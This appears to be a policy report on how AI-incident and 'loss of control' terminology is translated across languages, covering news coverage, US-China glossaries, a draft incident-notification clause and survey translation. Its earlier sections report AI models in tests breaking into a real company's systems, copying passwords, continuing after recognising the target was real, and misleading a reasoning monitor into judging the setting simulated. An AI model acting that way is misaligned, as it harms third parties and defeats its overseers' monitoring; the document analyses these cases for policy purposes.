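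Syzov correctly gives the causes as a wrong configuration and a "misunderstanding" (непорозуміння) between two companies. But Anthropic's "production infrastructure" means the live systems that a company uses, as opposed to test copies. Syzov translates it as виробнича інфраструктура, which most Ukrainians would take to mean factories and industrial plant. In a country where hackers have switched off the power, this makes the event sound far worse. A safer translation would be робочі системи ("working systems").

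The other word is "recognised", from Anthropic's report that one model recognised that it had reached a real system. Syzov uses визнав, which is right for recognising a state or a debt but here reads as "admitted", so the model seems to confess. A translator could avoid implying a confession or making a claim about the model's mind by writing that its recorded reasoning identified the system as real.

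The Thai headline also suggests guilt, but on the company's part, since it begins with รับ ("admits"). It then uses หลุด, which Thais use for things that come loose or slip out, such as an animal that gets off its rope. The word fits OpenAI's models, which broke out, better than Anthropic's, which had an open connection. PostToday explains only after the headline that the testing team had got the settings wrong, so people who read just the headline don't learn that it was an accident.

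Calcalist made a subtler change. Anthropic had written in July that the incidents were "closer to" an operational failure and that the line wasn't perfectly sharp. Calcalist dropped this hedge, writing that Anthropic had "emphasized" the incidents were not an alignment failure, a term the newspaper explained as a model independently breaking out of its constraints. Readers who learned the term from this article would find the September assessment confusing, because the models in it are misaligned although nobody accuses them of breaking out.

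ITPro's term "loss of control" is too strong by most definitions in use. Anthropic could stop the tests and did so on the day it found the first suspicious records, but it had failed for months to notice any reason to stop them.

The way an incident is described could sometimes have legal consequences. Article 17 of Taiwan's Act directs the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses of AI. It exempts research before actual use, but not testing in a "real environment" (實際環境). Suppose a Taiwanese laboratory ran a simulation and its model accidentally got onto the internet. The laboratory's lawyer would call it a failed simulation, while the victim's lawyer would call it a test in a real environment. The Act doesn't settle which description is right, so a translator of the incident report should avoid wording that favors either one.

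### Does a human enemy crowd out system failure?

The safety principle in Taiwan's Act mentions attacks but not internal faults, which supports the idea. Article 5 and the South Korean slide on controllability contradict it. The Act doesn't mention misalignment, but this proves little either way, because legislators in a peaceful country could easily leave out such a technical idea, and Taiwan's legislators left most details to later rules.

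The news reports don't support it either, since nobody in either one looks for foreign involvement. Syzov, writing for readers at war, blamed a configuration and a misunderstanding, and used milder language than the British trade press. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Irregular blames "human error". Its engineers thought they had made up a company name, but it matched a real web domain.

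These reports are weak evidence on misalignment in particular. Syzov wrote in early August, when Anthropic was still describing the cases as mainly an operational failure. If his article doesn't use the word "misalignment", the most likely reason is that he was following the company's account. A fairer test would compare Ukrainian coverage of the September assessment with Portuguese coverage, for example.

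The Hugging Face case suggests a narrower, more plausible claim. When nobody knows the cause of an incident, people will probably blame an enemy they know, but they can accept the actual cause once somebody explains it. A cyber agency should therefore add "AI system acting without an attacker" to its list of possible sources. Otherwise it may blame a hostile neighbour for a company's failed test, which is dangerous when tensions are high.

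### Does the vocabulary of cybersecurity help?

Describing an AI incident in cybersecurity terms helps the news spread. ThaiCERT issued its bulletin through an existing channel ten days after OpenAI's first disclosure. The OECD monitor's explanation for its classification begins with the break-in, which it calls unauthorised access. Calcalist could explain the exercises as "capture-the-flag", a competition that most security specialists have taken part in. A ministry with no AI specialists can therefore learn that something has happened and whom to call.

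But cyberattack vocabulary conveys the break-in more easily than the misalignment. Someone filling in an ordinary incident report would record how the intruder got in and have the open connection closed, but wouldn't record the model's behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models said they were in a simulation, and this time they were. Still, closing one connection doesn't deal with the behaviour.

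Irregular's account has the same gap. A mistaken name explains which company the models attacked, but not why they went outside at all. Irregular told Calcalist that it had given the models internal addresses for the target, that nobody had instructed them to go outside, and that in the vast majority of runs they didn't. An investigator would want to know what was different about the runs in which they did.

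Agencies could add two questions to their usual forms. What had people told the AI system to do, and what had they put off limits? What did it do when there were signs that it had gone too far? In Anthropic's cases, the answers would show that nobody had specified which systems were off limits, which is a lesson for testers. They would also show that one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, which is evidence about the model.

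Familiar methods can also fail in unfamiliar ways. When Anthropic checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents, it found that one kind of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Ordinary intrusion alarms can also be fooled, but not usually by an intruder's explanation of the intrusion.

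### Whose control?

There is little evidence in these countries that people hear "control" as control by an enemy or a supplier. Taiwan's Act uses "control" only in *neikong* (內控), the internal checks that government bodies must adopt when they use AI. The South Korean institute asks whether "humans" can control AI, which does not single out a rival power. ThaiCERT's phrase "escaped control" refers to the model escaping.

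The best evidence that "loss of control" can be understood as loss of national control comes from mainland China, where, according to Sheehan, "controllable" has referred partly to the country's own control over the technology. A Ukrainian or Taiwanese official who depends on foreign chips and models could easily worry about national control too. Official documents won't show how such an official understands the phrase, but a briefer can find out in advance by asking a few of them to complete the sentence "We could lose control of AI if...". If most of the answers mention Beijing, Moscow or an American company, the briefer needs to say each time who can no longer control what, as in "the operators can no longer stop the system".

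These findings are provisional. Taiwan, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine have more in common than cyberattacks, including close ties to the United States and large technology industries, and any of these could explain how their officials speak about AI. One law and one set of slides also can't represent a national outlook. Comparing Estonia with Portugal would be cleaner, because the EU AI Act applies in both, but Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007. If their agencies explained the Act to companies differently, the legislation couldn't be the reason, though many other differences between the countries would remain.

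### Where to start a briefing

A briefer who starts with hackers, a threat the audience already knows, will get attention quickly, and the audience will have staff, money and emergency phone numbers for the problem. But the cyber agency will probably then take charge of all AI risk, including biased or unreliable systems that it has no reason to understand. Some listeners will also conclude that AI risk just means hackers with better tools, and ask how to get those tools themselves.

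Starting with an AI system that goes wrong without an attacker keeps the subject relevant to health, transport and consumer regulators. But this approach takes longer to explain, and it can sound like science fiction or a luxury to people who spent the morning restoring a hospital's records. They may lose interest before the explanation is finished.

For a cyber agency, it seems best to start with a familiar break-in and then take away the attacker. The Anthropic case with the mistaken name is suitable:

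"In 2026, an AI model broke into a real company's systems and copied passwords. Its testers, not a foreign government or criminals, had told it to attack a made-up company with the same name, and they had left an internet connection open by mistake. The model worked out that the company was real and continued the attack."

Each sentence rules out an explanation that the audience might prefer. The third is needed even if time is short, because without it the model appears to have started hacking on its own initiative. The briefer can then introduce the local word for "misalignment" as the name for what the last sentence describes.

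With a health ministry, it is better to start with the unfamiliar threat, AI that causes harm without an attacker, and to use an example from the ministry's own work, such as a system that shortens waiting lists by discouraging the sickest patients from booking. The ministry then doesn't have to set aside the idea of an attacker to understand the risk. Hackers can come later, as people who might make the system behave this way on purpose.

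Both briefings need a short phrase for the new idea. "Harm without an attacker" is better than "malfunction", which suggests that the system broke down even though it may have pursued its task too well. In Ukrainian this can be шкода без нападника, and in Taiwan 非攻擊造成的損害, "harm not caused by an attack". The literal Hebrew version, נזק ללא תוקף, is easy to misread. Without vowel marks, תוקף can mean "attacker" or "validity", and ללא תוקף is the usual phrase for "void". A Hebrew briefer could instead write נזק שאיש לא התכוון לגרום, "harm that nobody meant to cause".

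The briefer should also date any judgment about the cause. A slide that accurately gave Anthropic's view in early August 2026, that its incidents were mainly operational failures, would have been wrong by the end of September. If the slide lists the events separately from the company's dated explanation, only the explanation needs replacing.

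## Defining "loss of control" between rival states

Negotiators need words that two governments will apply in the same way, while a briefer can choose words for one audience. American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI since 2019, but they still define "loss of control" differently. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, because officials can't use such a channel properly until they know which events to report.

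### Two glossaries instead of one

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. It is a "Track II" dialogue, in which scholars and former officials talk without committing their governments. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

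Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said in the Brookings panel discussion *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that before the first rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. The memos made it harder for either side to believe that the other didn't understand these failures. A side that believes this will expect the other to rush unsafe weapons into service, and will be tempted to hurry too.

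Parallel glossaries apply the same method to individual terms. Each side writes its own definitions, and the two lists come out together. Brookings (2024) published the first American list in August, and the Chinese counterpart is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each side then defined nine of them. Brookings published its nine definitions in March, and "loss of control" followed on 20 January 2026.

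In the entries on autonomous weapons, the American experts quote a Pentagon directive, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts quote a paper that China submitted to the UN, which proposes banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. These have at least five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon after activation. An armed drone that picks its own targets but has a stop button is therefore an autonomous weapon by the American definition, but falls outside China's proposed ban. Two diplomats could agree to "prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons" without noticing this difference.

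A single definition would have had to resolve the disagreement or hide it. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared what their governments' agencies had published instead of looking for a lowest common denominator. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese terminology group, said in the panel discussion that the aim was to understand why the two sides define terms differently. The experts also can't speak for their governments, and the American list carries a warning that none of its definitions is official.

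This method produces two definitions, while a treaty clause needs one that both sides accept. Officials may also read only their own side's list, in which case the comparison is wasted. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, still hoped in 2025 that the two countries could agree on a joint glossary. Parallel lists are good preparation for that, since they show negotiators which differences they need to resolve.

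### The two definitions, clause by clause

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They add that this can result from misalignment or from the system's ability to deceive, improve itself or copy itself. Most entries in their glossary have a footnote to a government document, but this one doesn't, so the wording appears to be their own.

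Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry for Tsinghua CISS. Li found no existing definition for AI in Chinese literature and built one from the general meaning of "control" and from TC260's 2025 framework. It has two alternative conditions:

- 人工智能系统不能按照人类预期的目标运行: the AI system can't run according to the goals that people intended.
- 人不能对人工智能系统的运行实施有效监督和干预: people can't effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

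The Chinese definition joins its two conditions with "or" (或者), so a system that fails to run as intended counts as out of control even if someone can switch it off at once. The American definition covers only what people can no longer do, not whether the system runs as intended.

For the Americans, misalignment is one possible cause of losing control, while for Li, a system that doesn't follow its intended goals is already out of control. An American researcher can speak of "a misaligned model under human control", and laboratories keep such models for study, but by Li's definition the phrase is close to a contradiction. Anthropic judged the Claude models' break-ins of 2026 misaligned but could stop them, so they were a loss of control in the Chinese sense but, on a strict reading, not in the American one.

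The definitions also differ more subtly in their use of "and" and "or". Strictly, people who are "unable to direct or oversee" a system can do neither. Under Li's wording, people lose control when they cannot effectively oversee *and* intervene, so losing either ability is enough. Technicians who can watch everything an AI trading system does but cannot stop it have lost control by Li's definition, while an American lawyer could argue that they still oversee the system. Few people read these words so strictly in either language, so a drafter should write "can do neither" or "can no longer do one of the two".

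Li also requires oversight to be "effective" (有效). A clerk who approves 500 AI decisions an hour formally oversees the system, and the American wording can be read as accepting this as sufficient. Li's wording makes it easier to object that the clerk isn't really checking the decisions.

Neither side's definition depends on how hard it would be to regain control, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this as the test in its main text. A system that ignores its operators for two minutes and then obeys could meet both definitions. A negotiator who wants to cover only disasters has to add the condition that control would be hard to regain.

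The American glossary has a separate entry for "AI controllability", the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output. A lack of controllability is different from loss of control. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, so its controllability is limited, but its owner can still turn it off. Chinese translators should be careful with this distinction, because 可控 ("controllable") and 失控 ("out of control") look like exact opposites.

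### The grammar of 失控

失控 (*shikong*) consists of 失, "lose", and 控, "control". Its subject is usually the thing that has gone out of control. 汽车失控 means that a car has gone out of control, while saying that a driver has lost control of a car takes a longer phrase, 司机失去对汽车的控制. 人工智能失控 ("AI *shikong*") therefore doesn't specify who had control before, or whether the AI resisted anyone. Li describes two meanings, one in which a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, and one in which people lose the ability to manage it.

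English "loss of control" can also leave out who loses control and what they lose control of, but the verb "lose" needs a subject, so "AI loses control" means that the AI used to control something. The English version of Li's entry uses this wording, translating 人工智能失控事件 as "incidents where AI loses control". In another passage, 失控风险 ("risks of loss of control") becomes "uncontrolled risks", which means risks that nobody is managing. "AI goes out of control" would be a safe translation of the verb. "People lose control of AI" is clearer, but a translator should use it only if the author means that.

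The same grammar explains the most surprising part of the Chinese entry. Li lists 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, the *shikong* of knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, below the definition. This is the warning in TC260's framework about terrorists who learn about such weapons from AI. Here the knowledge goes out of control, even though the AI system may be working normally and its owner may be able to stop it at any time.

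An English speaker would call this misuse or proliferation. It also fits Li's definition poorly, unless the developer had intended the model to refuse. Li may have included it only to record how officials use the word. But a Chinese negotiator who proposes talks on "loss-of-control risks" could have terrorists in mind, so the American side should ask whether the system has gone out of control or something people learned from it has.

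The list of weapons is also easy to mistranslate. 导 is short for 导弹, "missile", but English-speaking officials usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "CBRN". A translator who replaces the Chinese list with that abbreviation adds radiological weapons, such as radioactive "dirty bombs", and drops missiles.

### The scenario from TC260's framework

Li's main source for AI escaping human control is a passage in TC260's 2025 framework. It describes a sudden leap in intelligence beyond what anyone expected, after which AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, creating a risk that it will compete with humans for control.

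The scenario is much narrower than the definition that Li derived from it. A bus with faulty brakes meets the definition but does not involve a machine that seeks power. Copying appears in both the Chinese scenario and the American definition, and the "leap" in the scenario resembles self-improvement in the definition. Deception appears only in the American definition, and self-awareness appears only in TC260's scenario. Including self-awareness in a treaty could cause trouble, because a program could copy itself across the internet without being aware of anything, and nobody knows how to test for awareness.

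The Chinese wording is also more cautious than the English. TC260 writes that such a leap can't be ruled out (不排除), which Tsinghua CISS translates as "may". The Chinese heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which the English omits. An English reader may therefore conclude that a Chinese standards committee expects machines to become conscious.

A more serious change in the English translation makes testing sound mandatory. The Chinese sentence is 开发者定期进行测试, "developers regularly carry out tests", to judge whether a model might go out of control. The English version is "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing". The framework is voluntary, but an American negotiator relying on the English could mistake a recommendation for an obligation and later accuse China of not enforcing it.

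### An analogy with armed groups

Li suggests borrowing for AI the tests that international courts have used to decide when a state controls an armed group in another country. Under the test of "overall control", which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied in 1999, a state controls a group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. The test of "effective control", from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, is stricter and concerns particular acts. Li says it requires proof of direct orders, which is somewhat narrower than the court's wording.

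Li proposes replacing the armed group with "AI system". Suppose a port company trains an AI agent to run its cranes and plans its work each day, and one night the agent lowers a container onto a parked lorry. The company had overall control because it organised the agent's work, but it didn't have effective control because nobody ordered that movement. Almost everything an autonomous agent does is therefore outside effective control, including the work it does well.

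The courts developed these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what others did, not whether anybody can stop them. A state may be responsible for a militia that it can no longer call off. The analogy could help lawyers decide who pays for the lorry, but it would do harm in a definition of loss of control. A government could argue that it wasn't responsible for its AI system because it hadn't ordered the particular act.

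This confusion arises easily in the Chinese text because "effective oversight" (有效监督) and "effective control" (有效控制) begin with the same word. Li probably doesn't mean that oversight requires an order for every act. A drafter could avoid the confusion by writing "timely" oversight or specifying what the overseer must be able to do.

### Five cases

The table applies each definition to the same five events.

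| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent copies itself to servers abroad, and its developer can't find or stop the copies | Yes | Yes |
| A self-driving bus passes a red light because of a faulty sensor, and its operator stops it remotely | No | Yes, because it didn't run as intended |
| A chatbot in normal working order teaches a terrorist to make nerve gas | No | Listed as an example, but a poor fit with the definition |
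| A power company relies on AI for so long that its staff can no longer check or overrule it | Yes | Yes |
| Two navies' AI-guided drones follow orders, but each attack brings a heavier reply and neither government knows how to end the fighting | No, but another American entry covers it | No, as long as commanders can effectively oversee and recall the drones |

Small changes in the facts alter the answers. If the developer could delete the agent's copies, the American answer would change to "no" and the Chinese one would stay the same. If the bus ignored the remote command, both answers would be "yes".

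The power company is the hardest case so far. As long as the staff can still overrule the AI but never bother to, they aren't "unable" to act, so the American definition doesn't apply. Under the Chinese definition, someone could already object that their oversight isn't effective. Nothing breaks on any particular day, so an incident-reporting arrangement would probably miss the whole process.

The American experts' entry for the naval battle is "out of control AI-powered military crisis". It covers a technical chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, and also a crisis in which governments use AI weapons and can no longer tell which of their own actions will make matters worse. In the second case, the crisis is out of control even though the weapons may work exactly as commanded, so a translator who finds 军事危机失控 ("military crisis *shikong*") in a Chinese text shouldn't assume that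 an AI system has stopped following commands.

The terrorist case matters most for current diplomacy. An American official who wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists would find support in the Chinese entry on loss of control but not in the American one. The two sides could work on the same problem under different headings, each believing the other was neglecting it.

### How large is an existential risk?

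The American glossary also sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophic" and "existential" risk. An event is catastrophic if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. An event is existential if it would meet the same thresholds for the whole world.

A fifth of the world's population is about 1.7 billion people. An event that permanently harmed them all would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave more than six billion others unharmed, and the harm would not have to be death. The definition also covers temporary damage to infrastructure without casualties, so an outage that disabled half the world's power grids, phone networks and roads for a week would qualify. Most researchers who write about existential risk from AI mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity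 never recovers.

A footnote to the numbers cites Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's *How Much Is Enough?*, a book on American defence planning in the 1960s. Pentagon planners at the time thought they could deter Moscow if American missiles could destroy about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The glossary's thresholds thus seem to come from estimates of what would deter an enemy rather than what humanity could survive.

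Clear numbers are still useful, because each side can check whether a scenario meets them. But a Chinese reader who takes "existential risk" as a threat to human survival will think the American experts mean something far worse than they do. A translator should put the thresholds in brackets after the term, and do the same for "catastrophic", since 20% of a nation is almost 70 million people in the United States and about 2,000 in Tuvalu.

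### Earlier glossaries for nuclear weapons and cyberspace

American and Chinese scientists published a joint nuclear security glossary in 2008, through the US National Academies and a Chinese group on arms control. It pairs about 1,000 English and Chinese terms. This helps an interpreter find the right word quickly, but agreeing on what the word should cover is harder.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, produced their first joint glossary in 2015, with China leading the work. It had 227 terms on disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. In the panel discussion, Xiao cited a 2022 version that took ten years of difficult talks, and asked why China and the United States couldn't do something similar for AI. One reason is that decades of treaties and inspections had already settled the meaning of many nuclear terms before the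 glossary talks began. AI negotiators have no comparable set of agreed terms, and a ten-year process would be very slow for a field that changes so quickly.

The closest precedent is the cyber terminology project of the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University. Their experts agreed on 20 definitions in 2011 and 20 more in 2014, but they first had to deal with a disagreement about what the subject covered. Americans spoke of "cybersecurity", which meant protecting computers, networks and data. Russians preferred *informatsionnaya bezopasnost* (информационная безопасность), "information security", which also meant protecting society from harmful information. A foreign website that encourages protests could be a threat to information security in the Russian sense even if nobody hacks anything.

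The experts treated cyberspace as one part of a wider field of information and defined terms only for that part. This let them make progress, but the dispute about content remained. American and Chinese negotiators face the same choice with *anquan* (安全), which can cover both faulty software and political speech. They could agree to discuss only technical failures and attacks, provided they record that they have left content out. Otherwise one side may later assume that the definition covers content.

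### Have shared terms led to agreements?

In June 2013, two years after the first Russian–American definitions, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on measures to prevent a cyber incident from causing a crisis. They linked their national emergency response teams, set up a hotline and decided to send warnings through their nuclear risk reduction centres. The timing suggests that the experts' work may have helped, but official talks were also under way. The presidents' statement avoided both sides' preferred terms and used the neutral phrase "information and communications technologies", which was enough to agree on a hotline.

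The two governments had a channel but still disagreed about its purpose. In October 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, a case in which hacking and the spread of information were hard to separate.

Obama and Xi Jinping didn't need to define "cybersecurity" to reach their 2015 agreement. They described the forbidden act instead, promising that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Washington later accused Beijing of breaking the promise, and better definitions probably wouldn't have prevented that. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyberspace, made a similar point in the panel discussion, saying that governments spent years on rules for cyberspace but ended up accusing each other because they couldn't verify who was following the rules.

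Supporters of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have a stronger example in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experts' conversations may well have helped the presidents, but the published definitions probably weren't decisive. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, said in the panel discussion that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". But in *Laying the groundwork*, written before the glossary came out, Brookings reported that the two teams already agreed on the principle, and the United States had adopted it as policy in 2022.

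Governments find it easier to agree on definitions when they share the same fears. In 2009, Russia, China and four Central Asian states signed an agreement on information security with a list of terms attached. Their definition of "information war" included psychological pressure on a population, which already concerned all six governments. None of these cases shows that a glossary alone brought rivals to an agreement. A glossary more plausibly helps rivals discover misunderstandings before they sign, but this benefit is hard to measure because nobody records the disputes that were avoided.

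### The official dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then stopped. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, as aisafetychina reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a concern that would fall under loss of control in Li's entry.

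Chinese expert Xiao Qian recommended discussing narrow topics, including terminology and ways to communicate about incidents, and warned that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China wouldn't accept a risk assessment system defined by the United States alone. That objection supports using parallel definitions, at least at first, because neither government would have to adopt the other's vocabulary to take part.

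The first session took place in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), as part of the two countries' regular trade talks. Later that month, the presidents met in Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for one term:

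| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both countries had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, has the same meaning. An official who reads about a channel for 超级智能事件 ("superintelligence incidents") could reasonably think that an ordinary chatbot failure doesn't qualify. A better translation of the White House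 text would use 人工智能, the normal word for AI, and explain the American name in a note.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but hadn't gone into a definition. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

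The older glossary entries on "meaningful human control" show how vague "involved" is. The American experts say that operators must make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. The Chinese experts note that the phrase isn't an official military term, but understand it to mean that a human confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. An officer who switches on a system and then leaves it unattended is "involved", but wouldn't satisfy either side's experts. Negotiators who want a more precise definition could start by listing the steps at which someone has to decide.

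### What should count as an incident?

The incident channel has the most urgent need for a definition of "loss of control". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments often keep such details secret, so officials may have settled more than they have announced.

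"Loss of control" would be a poor threshold for sending an alert if each side used its own experts' definition. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a badly sealed test, and its developer stops it within an hour. By the American definition there was no loss of control, so Washington sends no alert. Beijing discovers the break-in, considers it an obvious loss of control and wonders why it wasn't alerted. Officials there may conclude that the break-in was deliberate, which is the misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent.

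The 2015 agreement on trade secrets suggests that negotiators could describe the event and leave out the disputed term. A clause could read: "If an AI system run by one side's companies or agencies enters the other side's computer systems against its operator's intentions, or if the operator cannot stop the system, that side shall notify the other at once." In Chinese, this could be 如一方企业或机构运营的人工智能系统违背运营者意图进入另一方的计算机系统，或运营者无法使该系统停止运行，该方应立即通报另一方。 Both versions name the operator, so readers don't have to infer from 失控 who lost control of what.

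The words "against its operator's intentions" exclude espionage, which no government would report anyway. They also create a loophole, because a government could say afterwards that an accidental break-in did not concern the other side, or that a deliberate one was an accident. No wording can close this loophole without a way to check such claims. The clause also doesn't cover terrorists who learn about weapons from a chatbot. If the Chinese side wants alerts about such cases, a separate sentence would be easier to agree on than a broader definition of "loss of control".

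## Comparing public fear of AI across languages

Even if negotiators agree on what "loss of control" means, their citizens may understand the words differently. Opinion polls can investigate this, but their questions also have to be translated, and a bad translation can make a country's public seem less worried than it is.

The Ipsos AI Monitor (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries. AI made 67% of people nervous in Canada, but only 45% in Italy and 41% in Brazil. A year earlier, the Pew Research Center had asked people in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. Italians tied with Americans as the most concerned, and Brazilians came fourth (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). An Italian minister could therefore cite one poll to show that voters are relaxed about AI and the other to show that they are alarmed.

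### Translating a questionnaire

Careful academic surveys use team translation. Two translators translate the questionnaire separately, then go over both versions with a reviewer who knows how surveys work. If they disagree, one person decides. The team then tries the questions on a small group and records the reasons for its choices, so that whoever repeats the survey in five years doesn't undo them.

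Disagreement between the translators helps catch poor word choices. For "nervous", one Italian translator might write *nervoso*, which looks like the English word but often means irritable, while the other might write *preoccupato*, "worried". A translator working alone could easily choose *nervoso* without noticing the problem, and back-translation wouldn't reveal it, because nearly everyone would translate *nervoso* back as "nervous".

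Cognitive interviews are better at finding such problems. An interviewer reads the question to perhaps 15 people, one at a time, and asks what they were thinking of when they answered. If several Italians talk about automated phone menus that get their words wrong, the question is measuring annoyance. The interviewer should also ask about the answer options, since "somewhat agree" may sound like real agreement in one language and polite doubt in another.

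Careful translation takes time, and a survey network can't do it centrally. In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a long-running collaboration of research institutes, every country uses the same questions in the same order, but the national institutes provide the local knowledge for translation and fieldwork (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*). The quality of the translation can therefore vary from country to country within one survey.

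### When can two averages be compared?

Measurement equivalence means that a question measures the same thing in each language. Researchers can test for it after the survey if they have asked several questions about the same attitude. Suppose people in Canada and Italy rate three statements from 0 to 10: "AI makes me nervous", "I worry about what AI could do" and "AI is developing too fast for comfort". Nobody can observe fear directly, so statisticians treat each answer as depending on it:

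answer = starting point + slope × fear

They usually check three levels of equivalence, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in both languages | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong together | The general structure of opinion |
| Metric | The slope, or how fast answers rise with fear | Differences within each country, such as between young and old |
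| Scalar | The starting point as well | National averages |

Answers to a question about feeling "nervous" might follow the rule 2 + 0.8 × fear in English but 0 + 0.8 × fear in Italian, because the Italian word fits people's feelings less well. A Canadian and an Italian who both have a fear of 5 would then answer 6 and 4. A newspaper would report that Italians are calmer, although both people are equally afraid. But the slopes are the same, so comparisons within each country still work. If old people's fear is 5 points higher than young people's, their answers will be 4 points higher in both languages.

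If the Italian slope were only 0.4, the same difference in fear would show up as 2 points in Italy, and age would seem to matter less there. If Italians rated the statement purely by how much chatbots annoy them, it wouldn't measure fear as the other two do, and even configural equivalence would fail.

If Canadians and Italians who give the same answers to the other two statements still answer differently about being nervous, something is wrong with the statement about being nervous. The Ipsos and Pew figures can't be tested this way because each comes from a single question about fear, with no other answers to compare it with.

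### Six countries in two polls

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous. It asked about excitement separately, so someone could say yes to both. Pew asked people to choose whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Country | Ipsos 2026: nervous | Pew 2025: more concerned | Pew 2025: equally both | Pew 2025: more excited |
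|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| United States | 64% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Brazil | 41% | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Japan | 31% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Israel | 30% | 21% | 34% | 29% |

Across the 22 countries that appear in both polls, the rank correlation between "nervous" and "more concerned" is only about 0.39. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A country's place in one poll is therefore a poor guide to its place in the other, although the United States is high in both, and Japan and Israel are low in both.

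Japan's low position also depends on which answers in the Pew table are counted. Counting only people who are mainly concerned makes Brazilians look far more worried than the Japanese. Adding those who are equally concerned and excited brings the share with at least some concern to 83% in Japan and 85% in Brazil.

### Why do Italy and Brazil look so different?

Canada and Italy are a good pair for testing the possible explanations. Italy is five points ahead of Canada in Pew's survey but 22 points behind in Ipsos's, so an explanation has to account for a 27-point swing.

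**Survey mode.** People may answer an interviewer differently from an online questionnaire. But Pew surveyed both Italians and Canadians by phone, and Ipsos surveyed both online, so the change in mode could produce the swing only if it affected the two groups very differently. Brazil is less clear, because Pew interviewed people there face to face. However, Pew also did this in Israel, where concern was among the lowest, so face-to-face interviews don't by themselves make people sound worried.

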